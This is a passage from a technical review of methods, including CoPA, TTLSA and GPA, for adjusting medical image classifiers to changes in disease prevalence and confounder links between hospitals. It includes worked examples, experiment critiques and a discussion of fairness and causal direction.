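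Without a confounder, the same correction is a standard remedy for label shift. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) notes that the new prevalence is usually unknown but sometimes available from outside sources. Tasche (2023), in *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification*, derived the conditional version, and Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, proved it again in simpler terms. Their proof shows that a hospital needs the new P(Y | Z) but not the new P(Z).

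They also give an example in which knowing the overall prevalence does not help. Suppose a disease affects 20% of younger and 40% of older patients at one site, and 10% and 50% at another. If the two age groups are equally large at each site, the overall prevalence is 30% at both. A correction for label shift would change nothing, although younger patients' risk is half as high at the second site.

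### How CoPA works

The method has three steps.

1. Estimate P(Y | Z) at each training site. If the confounder has a few categories, counting is enough. If there are several confounders or some are continuous, fit a small model that predicts the label from the confounders alone.
2. Train a network f(X, Z) with one positive output per label. For each training case, multiply the outputs by the estimated prevalence at that case's site, rescale them to sum to 1, and compare the result with the true label. Only the network changes during this step; the prevalence estimates stay fixed.
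3. At the new site, estimate P(Y | Z) from pairs of labels and confounder values. Multiply the network's outputs by this estimate, rescale, and choose the most probable label.

The algorithm printed by Nguyen and colleagues leaves out the rescaling. The omission doesn't change which label step 3 chooses, but it does affect training. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label. Without rescaling, this is −log P(y | z) − log f_y, and the first term does not depend on the network. The network would therefore learn the same thing as in ordinary training, including the training sites' prevalence, and step 3 would then apply a second prevalence. *Adapting to Shifting Correlations with Unlabeled Data Calibration* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, includes the rescaling in its formulas.

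CoPA can train on a single site because it assumes from the start what is stable across sites, whereas IRM has to learn this by comparing sites.

### Why the direction of the link drops out

The derivation doesn't depend on why Y and Z are associated. The association could come from a common cause, an effect of pneumonia on the choice of scanner, a scanner that infects patients, or a selected sample. Each of these affects the joint distribution P(Y, Z | E), but none changes how pneumonia and the scanner together produce the image. Once the hospital has measured its own P(Y | Z), it doesn't need to know which of them produced it to make predictions.

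The causal direction still affects how much data the hospital has to collect. If the scanner causes pneumonia and only the share of portable scans has changed, the old P(Y | Z) still holds, so the hospital needs no new data. If pneumonia causes the choice of scanner and only the prevalence of pneumonia has changed, the hospital needs just the new overall prevalence, because the odds of pneumonia change by the same factor for both scanners. If a common cause affects both, the hospital generally needs the prevalence for each scanner separately. A hospital that doesn't know the direction can measure the prevalence for each scanner in any case.

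The direction between the label and the *input* does matter. If the label is whether a radiologist's report mentions pneumonia, the image is a cause of the label, and P(X | Y, Z) can change just because the hospital sees more severe cases. CoPA is therefore only for anti-causal tasks, where the label causes the input.

### Adjusted accuracy in the worked example

The table adds CoPA to the earlier comparison of the scanner rule and the sign rule. It assumes that the model is given the scanner and the exact P(Y | Z) at the new site.

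| New site | Scanner rule | Sign rule | CoPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause: 70% of patients with a portable scan are ill, 30% of the others | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Common cause: 50% and 50% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Common cause: 10% and 90% | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Z → Y: only the share of portable scans changes | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Y → Z: only the share of ill patients changes, to 10% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.954 |
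| Y → Z or Z → Y: the mechanism weakens until Y and Z are independent, with half the patients ill | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

As before, the patch is stronger evidence than the scanner when the prevalence for that scanner is between 20% and 80%. Outside that range, the scanner determines the diagnosis. When the link between scanner and diagnosis reverses, CoPA reverses the scanner rule and regains the original 0.9.

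The 0.954 comes from using both rules. When only 10% of patients are ill, the odds of illness are 1:1 after a portable scan and 1:81 after a fixed one. The model therefore uses the patch for the 18% of patients with a portable scan and is right for 80% of them. It classifies everyone else as healthy, which is right for 81 out of 82. Its overall accuracy is 0.18 × 0.8 + 0.82 × 81/82 = 0.954.

No other rule based on the patch and the scanner is more accurate than CoPA at any of these sites, but accuracy may not be the right goal. Where 10% of patients are ill, CoPA finds only 72% of them, while the scanner rule finds 90%. But half of the patients the scanner rule flags are healthy, compared with a fifth of those CoPA flags. A hospital that worries more about missed cases can use the adjusted probabilities with a cutoff below 50%.

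The estimate of P(Y | Z) can be fairly rough in this example, because the diagnosis changes only if the estimate falls on the wrong side of 20% or 80%. If the true prevalence after a portable scan is 70%, the records of 100 such patients would give an estimate above 80% only about 1% of the time. But a badly outdated estimate is dangerous, because if the link has reversed and the hospital still uses the training site's figures, CoPA gives the same diagnoses as the scanner rule, with an accuracy of 0.1.

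### The experiments on synthetic data

Nguyen and colleagues generated synthetic data under three causal structures (a common cause, Y → Z, and Z → Y), using the coefficient β described earlier. They trained on either 10,000 cases from each of two sites (β = 0.9 and 0.7) or 20,000 cases from one site (β = 0.9), and tested on 1,000 cases with β = 0.3.

The experiments used two kinds of input. One was a pair of numbers that mixed a noisy signal of the label with a clear signal of the confounder. The other was a handwritten digit whose shape depended on the label (0–4 or 5–9) and whose colour depended on the confounder. Testing both inputs with three links between label and confounder and two training setups gave 12 comparisons.

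The baselines were ordinary training, IRM, DANN, CORAL, group DRO and IWDANN, a version of DANN that reweights labels to account for label shift. Nguyen and colleagues scored all methods by F1,

F1 = 2 · TP / (2 · TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of positive cases the model finds, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of positive cases it misses. With a common cause, CoPA had the highest F1 in both training setups. It even beat a model trained on greyscale digits, which could not use colour at all. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to label shift, which the greyscale model does not correct for.

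The simulation's equations imply that, under all three links, positive cases make up 48% and 41% of the two training sites but only 3% of the test site. The conditional prevalence changes as follows.

| Link | Positive if Z = 1, training sites | Positive if Z = 1, test site | Positive if Z = 0, training sites | Positive if Z = 0, test site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | 95% and 79% | 5% | 1% and 4% | 2% |
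| Y → Z | 90% and 70% | 5% | 8% and 18% | 2% |
| Z → Y | 96% and 83% | 7% | 0% and 0% | 0% |

The experiment is therefore at least as much a test of label shift as of an unstable link. For the common cause and the paired numbers, one can calculate from the equations how ideal models with unlimited training data would score at the test site:

| Ideal model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Uses the confounder as in the training data | 0.17 |
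| Ignores the confounder and assumes the training prevalence | 0.29 |
| Ignores the confounder but knows the new overall prevalence | 0.37 |
| CoPA, with the exact new P(Y \| Z) | 0.39 |

Most of CoPA's lead over a model that ignores the confounder comes from accounting for positive cases having become rare. Using a separate prevalence for each value of the confounder, which is the part specific to CoPA, adds only 0.02 because the label and the confounder are almost independent at the test site.

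CoPA picks the most probable label, which maximises accuracy but, as *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) shows, does not maximise F1. With the best cutoff for F1, the ideal model that ignores the confounder would reach 0.47 and CoPA 0.48. Finding that cutoff also requires some knowledge of the new site, but much less than CoPA uses.

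In the Z → Y case, the causal mechanism changes, so the harmless case where only P(Z) changes remains untested. No case with Z = 0 is positive at any site, so knowing the confounder gives the label for half of the cases without looking at the input. This helps explain why the greyscale model could do badly. The results support the claim that CoPA can handle a changed causal mechanism once someone has measured the change, but they provide no evidence about whether causal links are more stable than spurious ones.

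### The experiments on medical images

The skin-lesion data come from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. Nguyen and colleagues describe about 70,000 images, but the ten sites in their table total 62,258. The task is to detect melanoma, and the confounders are age, sex and the lesion's location on the body. They trained on seven sites, validated on one from New York, and tested on another from New York (3,186 images, 20.8% melanoma) and one from Sydney (1,884 images, 7.1% melanoma).

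The Massachusetts site has almost no melanomas, so CoPA's estimate of its prevalence is close to zero. The model therefore predicts "no melanoma" with near certainty before it uses the image, and the site's 9,251 images hardly affect the network. In ordinary training, those images could teach the network to associate the look of the site's photographs with the absence of melanoma.

For pneumonia, Nguyen and colleagues trained on the chest X-ray collection CXR8 (26,202 images, 4.9% with pneumonia) and tested on PadChest (4,592 images, 8.2%). The confounders were age, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. The label shift between these collections is much smaller than in the simulation. However, Nguyen and colleagues chose the best version of each model on a third collection, CheXpert, where 63.5% of images show pneumonia. This may have hurt the baselines, since a model that does well on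 CheXpert may give too many false alarms where pneumonia is rare.

CoPA had a higher F1 than the baselines at both skin-lesion test sites and on PadChest. These results are better evidence than the simulation because nobody constructed the data to satisfy CoPA's assumption. In the skin-lesion data, for example, the assumption is unlikely to hold exactly because the recorded confounders do not include the camera.

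Nguyen and colleagues also varied the quality of the prevalence estimate. In the simulation, they normally estimated it from 1,000 pairs of labels and confounder values, but also tried sample sizes from 10 to 100,000. More pairs generally gave a higher F1, as expected, since a sample of 10 from the test site contains no positive case 71% of the time. Assuming that all labels were equally common usually worked badly. Using the overall prevalence P(Y) in place of P(Y | Z) was acceptable in Sydney and, as the calculation above suggests, when the label and confounder were almost independent. When they withheld the confounder at the test site and averaged over its possible values, CoPA occasionally still beat ordinary training.

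### Did the baselines have a fair chance?

Unlike the baselines, CoPA received labels from the test site. In the simulation, it received 1,000 extra pairs of labels and confounder values, as many as there were test cases. The real data had no extra pairs, so Nguyen and colleagues split each test site in half, fitted the prevalence model on one half and applied it to the other, then swapped the halves. No patient's label influenced their own prediction, but for the New York test site the estimates relied on the diagnoses of about 1,600 other patients from the same site. DANN, CORAL and IWDANN had access to unlabelled images from the test site, but these are no substitute for labels.

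The experiments thus show that a model given the new site's P(Y | Z) can beat models without it, but not that CoPA generalises better than the baselines to a site about which nothing is known. In their 2024 follow-up, Nguyen and colleagues say that needing such pairs may be unrealistic, and propose estimating the prevalence from unlabelled data instead.

Several baselines were also poorly suited to the task. DANN and CORAL impose the marginal constraint, which is wrong for anti-causal tasks when prevalence differs between sites. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) confirms that label shift is a problem for IRM in such tasks too, so Wang and Veitch's reweighted version would have been a stronger baseline. For group DRO on the skin lesions, Nguyen and colleagues defined the groups by the confounders alone, but the worked example showed that groups defined without the label can favour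 the shortcut.

The most informative missing baseline is an ordinary classifier, trained on image and confounder, whose probabilities are multiplied by P_b(Y | Z) / P_a(Y | Z) and then rescaled. In theory this gives the same answer as CoPA, so a comparison would show whether CoPA's special training adds anything or whether using the new prevalence accounts for all of the gain.

Teisseyre and Mielniczuk tested this kind of correction on intensive-care records, estimating the new prevalences from unlabelled data. In one test, they resampled the records so that chronic obstructive pulmonary disease affected 5% of all patients in the training data, but 5% of younger and 75% of older patients in the test data. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy among ill and among healthy patients, was 0.51 without a correction, 0.63 with a correction for the overall prevalence, and 0.80 with a correction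 for the prevalence in each age group. This shift is extreme, but the result shows that the conditional correction can improve accuracy a lot when the link at the new site is strong, a case that Nguyen and colleagues' simulation did not test.

Correcting for the overall prevalence alone can also help. Godau and colleagues trained networks for 30 medical image tasks and resampled the test data so that the most common class was up to ten times as common as the rarest. Recalibrating the networks with the new prevalences reduced the error rate by 25% on average, and slightly wrong prevalences gave similar results. Only one of 53 publications that used the same data sets mentioned recalibration.

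### When the adjustment fails

CoPA cannot adjust for a combination of label and confounder that was missing from the training data. Tasche formally requires that anything impossible at the training site also be impossible at the new one. For example, in the Parkinson's data set where every Canadian participant has the disease, a model can't learn what a healthy Canadian sounds like, even if the true prevalence in Canada is known.

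The method also assumes that P(X | Y, Z) is the same at both sites, which requires Z to include every confounder that matters, as Nguyen and colleagues (2024) acknowledge. If the hospitals process images differently in a way that breaks this assumption, the likelihood ratio the network learned at one hospital is wrong at the other, and using the correct prevalence does not fix it.

Unlabelled data from the new site can't confirm that the mechanism is stable. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms*, gives the example of a pollution sensor. A rise in its readings at a new site could mean that average pollution has risen to 2, if the sensor responds to pollution as before. But the same readings also fit an average of 1, if instead the distribution of pollution given the reading has stayed the same.

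Choi then used real air-quality data to test prediction intervals that assume a stable sensor. When Choi resampled the data without changing how the sensors responded, the adjustment made the intervals contain the true value more often. Under real changes, from spring to autumn or from one year to the next, the intervals contained the true value much less often than intended. Choi had to infer the change in pollution from unlabelled readings, so errors in that estimate may be partly responsible, along with changes in how the sensors responded.

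## Can the new site's prevalence be estimated without labels?

A new hospital may have plenty of X-rays before it has reliable diagnoses for them, but the unlabelled images still contain information about prevalence. In the worked example, a hazy patch appears on the X-rays of 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones at every site. If 26% of a hospital's X-rays show a patch, 10% of its patients must be ill, because 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. Similar reasoning can recover the joint distribution of the label and the confounder, so a model can adjust its predictions without the labels that CoPA requires.

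### Expectation–maximisation for label shift

The standard method, published by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker in 2002, uses expectation–maximisation (EM), a general algorithm for estimation with missing data, which here are the new site's labels. It starts from the training prevalence and alternates between two steps, described in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019). Let π(y) be the current estimate of the new site's prevalence, and let a be the training site.

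- **E step:** Correct the model's probabilities for each unlabelled input xₙ, using the current estimate: q(y | xₙ) ∝ P_a(y | xₙ) · π(y) / P_a(y), rescaled to sum to 1.
- **M step:** Average the corrected probabilities over all N inputs to get a new estimate: π(y) = (1/N) Σₙ q(y | xₙ).

The steps repeat until the estimate stops changing. Neither step needs a model of P(X | Y), so the method works for images as easily as for a single test result. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) notes that Peters and Coberly had already studied the same algorithm in 1976. It also shows that, under label shift, the algorithm finds the true prevalence when given the exact distributions.

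Suppose half the patients are ill at the training site and 10% at the new one. A model that sees only the patch gives patients with a patch an 80% chance of illness and the others 20%. At the new site, where 26% of patients have a patch, these chances average 0.26 × 80% + 0.74 × 20% = 35.6%, which is the first estimate. Replacing the training site's 50% with this estimate lowers the two chances to 69% and 12%, and their average to 26.9%. After ten rounds the estimate is 11.9%, and it keeps approaching 10%.

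Another method solves the equation in the opening paragraph directly, using the model's error rates on labelled data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) describes this as estimation from the confusion matrix, the table of how often the model predicts each label for each true label.

### From the label to the pair of label and confounder

EM for the label alone assumes that P(X | Y) is stable, so it can fail when the link between the label and the confounder changes. In the worked example, 90% of training patients with a portable scan are ill, compared with 10% of those with a fixed one. If these figures are reversed at the new site, the overall prevalence is still 50%. The model's average predicted probability of illness is also 50%, so EM changes nothing. The model still predicts illness from the scanner type and is right for only 10% of patients.

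Test-Time Label-Shift Adaptation (TTLSA), the method of Sun and colleagues, avoids this by treating each combination of label and confounder as a label of its own. A network learns to predict all four combinations, and EM estimates their shares at the new site:

- **E step:** q(y, z | xₙ) ∝ P_a(y, z | xₙ) · π(y, z) / P_a(y, z).
- **M step:** π(y, z) = (1/N) Σₙ q(y, z | xₙ).

TTLSA predicts the label by summing the final probabilities over the values of the confounder. It requires the confounder in the training data but not in the new site's data.

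The table shows the first E step for 100 X-rays from the site where the link has reversed.

| X-ray | Number | Chance of illness in the first E step |
|---|---|---|
| Portable scan, patch | 13 | 36/37 |
| Portable scan, no patch | 37 | 9/13 |
| Fixed scan, patch | 37 | 4/13 |
| Fixed scan, no patch | 13 | 1/37 |

The M step estimates the number of ill patients with a portable scan as 13 × 36/37 + 37 × 9/13 = 38.3, so the estimated prevalence among the 50 patients with portable scans falls from 90% to 77%. The scanner outweighs the patch only when this estimate is above 80%, so the model now classifies by the patch and its accuracy rises from 0.1 to 0.8. Later rounds lower the estimate to 57%, 41%, 30%, 23% and just under 20%. At just under 20%, the model starts to classify every patient with a portable scan as healthy and every patient with a fixed scan as ill, and its accuracy reaches 0.9.

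Sun and colleagues train the network with logit adjustment, then restore the training shares and calibrate the probabilities before running EM. If there are many groups, they suggest adding a few imaginary cases to each to stabilise the estimates.

As with CoPA, the formulas are the same for every kind of link, but knowing the link can reduce the number of quantities to estimate. If the label causes the confounder and only P(Y) has changed, ordinary EM is enough and estimates one number, whereas TTLSA estimates three, since the four shares sum to 1.

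### What the method needs

EM can estimate the four groups' shares only if different mixes of groups produce different distributions of inputs. If the patch were equally common among ill and healthy patients, EM would never move from its starting estimate. If the X-ray did not reveal the scanner, many combinations of the four shares would fit the same images. When each mix does produce a different distribution, the likelihood has a single peak, so EM can't get stuck on a lower one.

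The requirement is easier to meet if the new site records the confounder. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* derives sufficient conditions for one model of how P(Y, Z) changes. For a binary confounder, these conditions require that the rest of the input be informative about the label within both groups and that no input determine the label with certainty.

Weak evidence also makes the estimate imprecise. With 50 portable scans and a true prevalence of 10%, the estimate from the patch has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Diagnosing all 50 patients would reduce it to 4 points. In this example, about six unlabelled X-rays provide as much information about prevalence as one labelled case.

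**Calibrated probabilities.** A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the patients to whom it gives a 70% chance of illness are ill. EM treats the model's probabilities as exact. Suppose an overconfident model gives chances of 95% and 5% where 80% and 20% would be right. At the site with 10% prevalence, EM would converge to 23%. With an underconfident model that gives 70% and 30%, EM would estimate a prevalence of zero, and the corrected model would classify everyone as healthy.

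A common remedy, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a constant T. This can still leave the average predicted share of each label wrong, even on data like the training data. Bias-corrected temperature scaling therefore adds a constant for each label, or for each group m in TTLSA:

P(m | x) ∝ exp(score_m(x) / T + b_m).

One fits T and the constants b_m on labelled data that the network has not trained on.

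Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, measured how much calibration matters. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and drew test sets with very uneven label shares. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated ratios between new and old shares, in thousandths, with 2,500 cases used for calibration. RLLS is a confusion-matrix method. LEIP, their own method, updates the shares one case at a time, starting with the most confident predictions. Vector scaling, a more flexible calibration method, gives each label its own scaling factor as well as its own constant.

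| Calibration | RLLS | EM | LEIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.27 | 14.06 | 12.62 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.03 | 9.53 | 7.57 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 4.66 | 3.16 | 2.07 |
| Vector scaling | 4.07 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

EM was much worse than RLLS without calibration and much better with vector scaling. But when the shift was mild and only 1,000 cases were available for calibration, counting the predicted labels had the lowest error of any method (1.41), so correcting for a small shift can introduce more error than it removes.

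### How TTLSA performed

Sun and colleagues tested TTLSA on 21 distributions of label and confounder, ranging from a strong association in one direction to an equally strong one in the other. The training data were near one end of this range. The datasets were coloured MNIST and CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. For CheXpert, the label was pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and the confounder was the patient's sex. The X-ray model was a logistic regression on the output of a pretrained image network.

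| Model | AUC as the link moves from its training value to the reverse |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Declines steadily |
| Trained to ignore the confounder | Stays about the same |
| TTLSA | High at both ends and lower in the middle, a U shape |

The worked example explains the U shape. At either extreme, the confounder is strong evidence about the label once the direction of the association is known. In the middle, it provides no information about the label, and TTLSA did about as well as the models that did not use it. With 64 unlabelled cases, TTLSA outperformed those models when the link was strong, and with 512 its performance came closer to that of a version given the true shares.

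These tests resampled a single collection, which changes P(Y, Z) but not P(X | Y, Z), so TTLSA's main assumption held by design. They measure how much the method can gain when that assumption holds, but not how often it holds in real hospitals.

When Sun and colleagues left out calibration on CheXpert, every method had a lower AUC and more variable results. TTLSA still outperformed the models that ignored the confounder, but it fell well behind the version that used the true shares. Poor calibration therefore seems to hurt performance mainly by making the estimated shares less accurate.

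They also used four standard benchmarks. CivilComments, the only one not yet described, consists of online comments. The label is whether a comment is toxic, and the confounder is whether it concerns a minority group. The table gives accuracy in the worst group, followed by average accuracy.

| Method | CelebA (hair colour) | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.8 / 95.9 | 85.8 / 93.2 | 68.6 / 82.7 | 68.2 / 88.0 |
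| Group DRO | 87.4 / 94.7 | 88.0 / 93.1 | 76.8 / 81.2 | 79.7 / 84.5 |
| Subsampling | 87.1 / 93.4 | 88.9 / 93.5 | 67.9 / 72.2 | 76.6 / 79.6 |
| Logit adjustment / TTLSA | 84.7 / 95.6 | 88.4 / 95.2 | 76.3 / 82.6 | 79.3 / 85.0 |

The last row combines two models. Its worst-group figures come from logit adjustment without EM, and its averages from full TTLSA.

TTLSA clearly beat ordinary training in average performance only on Waterbirds, where the largest group's share fell from 73% in the training data to 39% in the test data. The shares changed little in CelebA and MultiNLI, so there was little to correct. In CivilComments, the largest group's share grew from 55% to 65%, and ordinary training did three points better than TTLSA. Sun and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had optimised its representation for that group, which helped more than correcting the shares did.

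Adaptation can also harm rare groups. For models selected by their worst-group accuracy, Sun and colleagues also report the accuracy of each group after EM:

| Data set | Worst group before EM | Worst group after EM |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 84.7 | 51.3 |
| Waterbirds | 88.4 | 93.7 |
| MultiNLI | 76.3 | 63.8 |
| CivilComments | 79.3 | 74.9 |

In CelebA the worst group is blond men. They are rare in the test data too, so the corrected model needs stronger evidence to predict "blond" for a man. It makes more correct predictions overall but misses about half of the blond men. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in CIFAR-10, where adaptation under extreme shifts slightly increased accuracy but clearly reduced average recall (the share of each label's cases that the model finds, averaged over labels). As with CoPA, a lower cutoff for a rare label would let the model find more cases with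 that label.

TTLSA can also train when the confounder is recorded for only some cases, by first predicting the missing values. When only one training case in 16 had a recorded confounder, accuracy barely fell on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, but worst-group accuracy fell to 77.2% on CelebA and 66.6% on CivilComments. Sun and colleagues' claim that predicting the missing values barely reduces accuracy therefore held on only two of these four datasets.

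### Continuous, multiple and missing confounders

TTLSA needs a separate output for every combination of label and confounder. Ten age bands, two sexes and five locations on the body would already make 100 groups for each label. Generalized Prevalence Adjustment (GPA), which Nguyen and colleagues introduced in their 2024 follow-up to CoPA, estimates P(Y | Z) instead of the joint distribution. As in CoPA, a network f(X, Z) learns the stable part and a smaller model g(Z) learns the prevalence. At the new site, GPA fits g to pairs of inputs and confounder values, without labels:

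- **E step:** q(y | xₙ, zₙ) ∝ g(y | zₙ) · f_y(xₙ, zₙ).
- **M step:** choose g to maximise Σₙ Σ_y q(y | xₙ, zₙ) · log g(y | zₙ).

The M step trains g as usual, except that the labels are probabilities. g can take several confounders at once, and it can take age as a number, so patients of similar ages contribute to each other's estimates. Nguyen and colleagues stop after five rounds. With evidence as weak as the hazy patch, five rounds would bring the estimate from the training prevalence of 90% down to only 23% when the truth is 10%. More informative images need fewer rounds.

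The Conditional Probability Shift Model (CPSM) of Teisseyre and Mielniczuk works in the same way but uses multinomial logistic regression for g. In synthetic data, it remained clearly better than label-shift methods when the overall prevalence stayed at 5% and only its distribution across confounder values changed. On intensive-care records, they compared it with SEES, which reweights the training data to match the new site's inputs. With logistic regression as the classifier and age as the confounder, CPSM was usually better when 5% or 10% of training patients had the disease, while SEES was usually better at 20%. CPSM took about 91 seconds and SEES took 429.

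GPA can also make predictions when the confounder is missing at the new site. During training, it randomly replaces confounder values with a placeholder outside their normal range. For example, ages from 0 to 100 are rescaled to between 1 and 2, so that 0 can mean "missing". The network learns to predict both with and without the confounder. If the confounder is missing for everyone, EM estimates only the overall prevalence P(Y).

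This fallback is weaker than TTLSA when the link changes. At the site with the reversed link, the overall prevalence is still 50%, so a model trained on the worked example would keep relying on the scanner. TTLSA could correct this by inferring the scanner from the image. Nguyen and colleagues did not use TTLSA as a baseline, so their experiments don't show how often this weakness matters in practice.

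On coloured MNIST, GPA had a slightly lower F1 than CoPA, as expected given that CoPA had access to labels from the test site, but it beat the other baselines. Withholding the colour from GPA reduced its F1 by one to two points. On skin lesions and chest X-rays, GPA generally did better than CoPA. The chest X-ray test sites included VinDR, a collection of 13,369 images with no recorded ages, where GPA could use the placeholder for the missing ages.

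Surprisingly, a method without labels beat one with them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that EM estimated prevalence better and perhaps reduced overfitting. But GPA also calibrates its network and trains with placeholders, and either could have contributed. The result is good evidence for the whole method but weak evidence that unlabelled cases are better than labelled ones for estimating prevalence.

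### Other recent estimators

*Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* estimates the change in P(Y, Z) directly instead of using EM. For each label, it models the ratio of new to old density as exp(α_y + β_y · z) and fits the coefficients that best explain how the new inputs differ from the old ones. On Waterbirds, with the background recorded and a simple classifier on fixed image features, this raised accuracy from 73.8% to 90.7%, compared with 93.6% for a model trained on the test labels. The gain was larger than TTLSA's partly because the baseline was much worse.

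The same correction can help a site judge a model before it has labels. The uncorrected analysis estimated the original classifier's AUC at 0.932, but the true value was 0.786. For the corrected classifier, the estimate was 0.897, and the true value of 0.930 fell within the confidence interval.

Unlabelled data can be almost as informative as labels when the classifier is good. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) simulated shifts with 150 labels and 4,500 cases. It measured error as the total variation distance between the estimated and true label shares, which is the share of cases one would have to relabel to make the two match. This distance was 0.356 without a correction, 0.068 with EM and 0.062 when the labels were known. EM chose from a shortlist of labels for each case, and when about 20% of the shortlists were wrong, the distance rose to 0.109,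 still far below the uncorrected distance.

Other methods update the estimate as new cases arrive. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) adds imaginary cases to EM, as TTLSA can, but learns how many to add for each label. It also has a version that processes one case at a time. *Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bayesian Conditional Priors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers images that can have several labels. Its method picks one label predicted with high confidence and estimates how common the others are alongside it, using this predicted label in place of the recorded confounder. This raised mean average precision from 57.3 to 69.2 for one version of the image and text model CLIP.

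### When the new site differs in other ways

All these methods can report a change in prevalence when only the way the inputs arise has changed. Suppose 10% of patients are ill at both hospitals, but the new one processes its images differently, so the share of healthy patients who appear to have a patch rises from 20% to 40%. The patch then appears on 44% of X-rays, and EM estimates that 40% of patients are ill. This raises the estimated chance of illness for a patient with a patch from 31% to 73%, when the true figure is 18%. Without the correction, the model would classify everyone as healthy and be right 90% of the time, so the correction lowers its accuracy to 62%.

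As with the pollution sensor, the unlabelled data do not reveal the error, because a prevalence of 40% predicts exactly the observed share of patches. More generally, Tasche shows that if label and covariate shift can both occur, the new site's inputs alone do not determine the shift. EM never makes the fit to the inputs worse from one round to the next. A poor fit at the end suggests that label shift can't be the whole explanation, but a good fit does not prove that it is. In this example, diagnosing even 100 random patients would almost certainly expose the error, since about 10 would be ill instead of 40.

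The problem also arises if the hospitals define or record the label or the confounder differently. Sun and colleagues warn that the adaptation could absorb such differences and give biased results.

### Should a model encode sex or age?

TTLSA works without a recorded confounder only if the model can infer the confounder from the input, but a common worry about medical models is that they can do this. Sun and colleagues cite a 2022 paper in which Ben Glocker and colleagues pointed out that the internal representations of chest X-ray models may contain a patient's sex and age, and argued that this could bias diagnoses. Sun and colleagues confirmed that the information is there. A simple classifier on such a representation identified sex with an AUC of 0.973 and age group with 0.914, compared with 0.861 for pleural effusion.

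They conclude instead that if the disease is more common among men at one hospital and among women at another, a model must be able to recognise sex to adjust to each hospital, and will otherwise make avoidable mistakes. Their CheXpert results support both this argument and the worry, because encoding sex was harmful when the model kept using the old association and useful when it learned the new one.

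A hospital that records sex can instead take image features with the sex information removed and combine them with the measured or estimated prevalence for each sex. This method loses accuracy if the disease looks different in men and women, but it does not need the image to reveal the patient's sex.

The adjustment may be unfair even if it improves accuracy. Two patients with the same signs of disease can receive different diagnoses because the disease is less common in one patient's group. The results for blond men in CelebA show how badly this can affect a rare group. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that using such attributes may be objectionable or forbidden regardless of its effect on accuracy, and that anyone who uses them should check that patients benefit.

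## What can be done when the direction of the link is unknown?

A hospital choosing between these methods may not know whether pneumonia affects the choice of scanner, the scanner affects pneumonia, or something else explains the association. As the invented archive showed, the hospital can't find out from its own data, however many patients it has.

Most methods for inferring causal graphs look for independences in the data. As *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* explains, two graphs imply the same independences if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same v-structures. A v-structure consists of two variables that both cause a third but are not directly connected to each other. In diagnosis, Y and Z both cause the image X, but the three variables don't form a v-structure if Y and Z are also connected. The graphs with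 Y → Z and Z → Y therefore both imply no independences. A hidden common cause or selection also leaves all three variables dependent.

Some methods infer more by assuming a particular form for the mechanisms, such as non-Gaussian noise, but they can give wrong answers if the assumption is false. Karlsson and Krijthe (2022) point out in *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments* that, in general, a single data set can't rule out a hidden common cause.

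### Comparing several sites

Suppose the label Y causes the confounder Z, so that the mechanisms are P(Y) and P(Z | Y). If either changes, P(Z) and P(Y | Z) both change, unless the effects happen to cancel. We can therefore identify the direction if only one mechanism changes and there is no hidden common cause. The following example uses three invented hospitals with 1,000 patients each.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
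|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, portable scan | 260 | 130 | 160 |
| Ill, fixed scan | 140 | 70 | 40 |
| Healthy, portable scan | 240 | 320 | 160 |
| Healthy, fixed scan | 360 | 480 | 640 |
| P(Y): ill | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| P(Z): portable | 50% | 45% | 32% |
| P(Y \| Z): ill, if portable / if fixed | 52% / 28% | 29% / 13% | 50% / 6% |
| P(Z \| Y): portable, if ill / if healthy | 65% / 40% | 65% / 40% | 80% / 20% |

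Hospitals A and B have the same P(Z | Y), and B and C have the same P(Y). This fits pneumonia affecting the choice of scanner, with A having more pneumonia and C having a different policy for choosing scanners. If the scanner caused pneumonia, both mechanisms, P(Z) and P(Y | Z), would have to differ between every pair of hospitals.

*Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments* proposes the Mechanism Shift Score, which is the number of a graph's mechanisms that differ between two sites, summed over all pairs. Y → Z scores 4 here, with one change between A and B, one between B and C, and two between A and C. Z → Y scores 6, and the lower score favours Y → Z. Comparing pairs matters because none of the four distributions is the same at all three hospitals.

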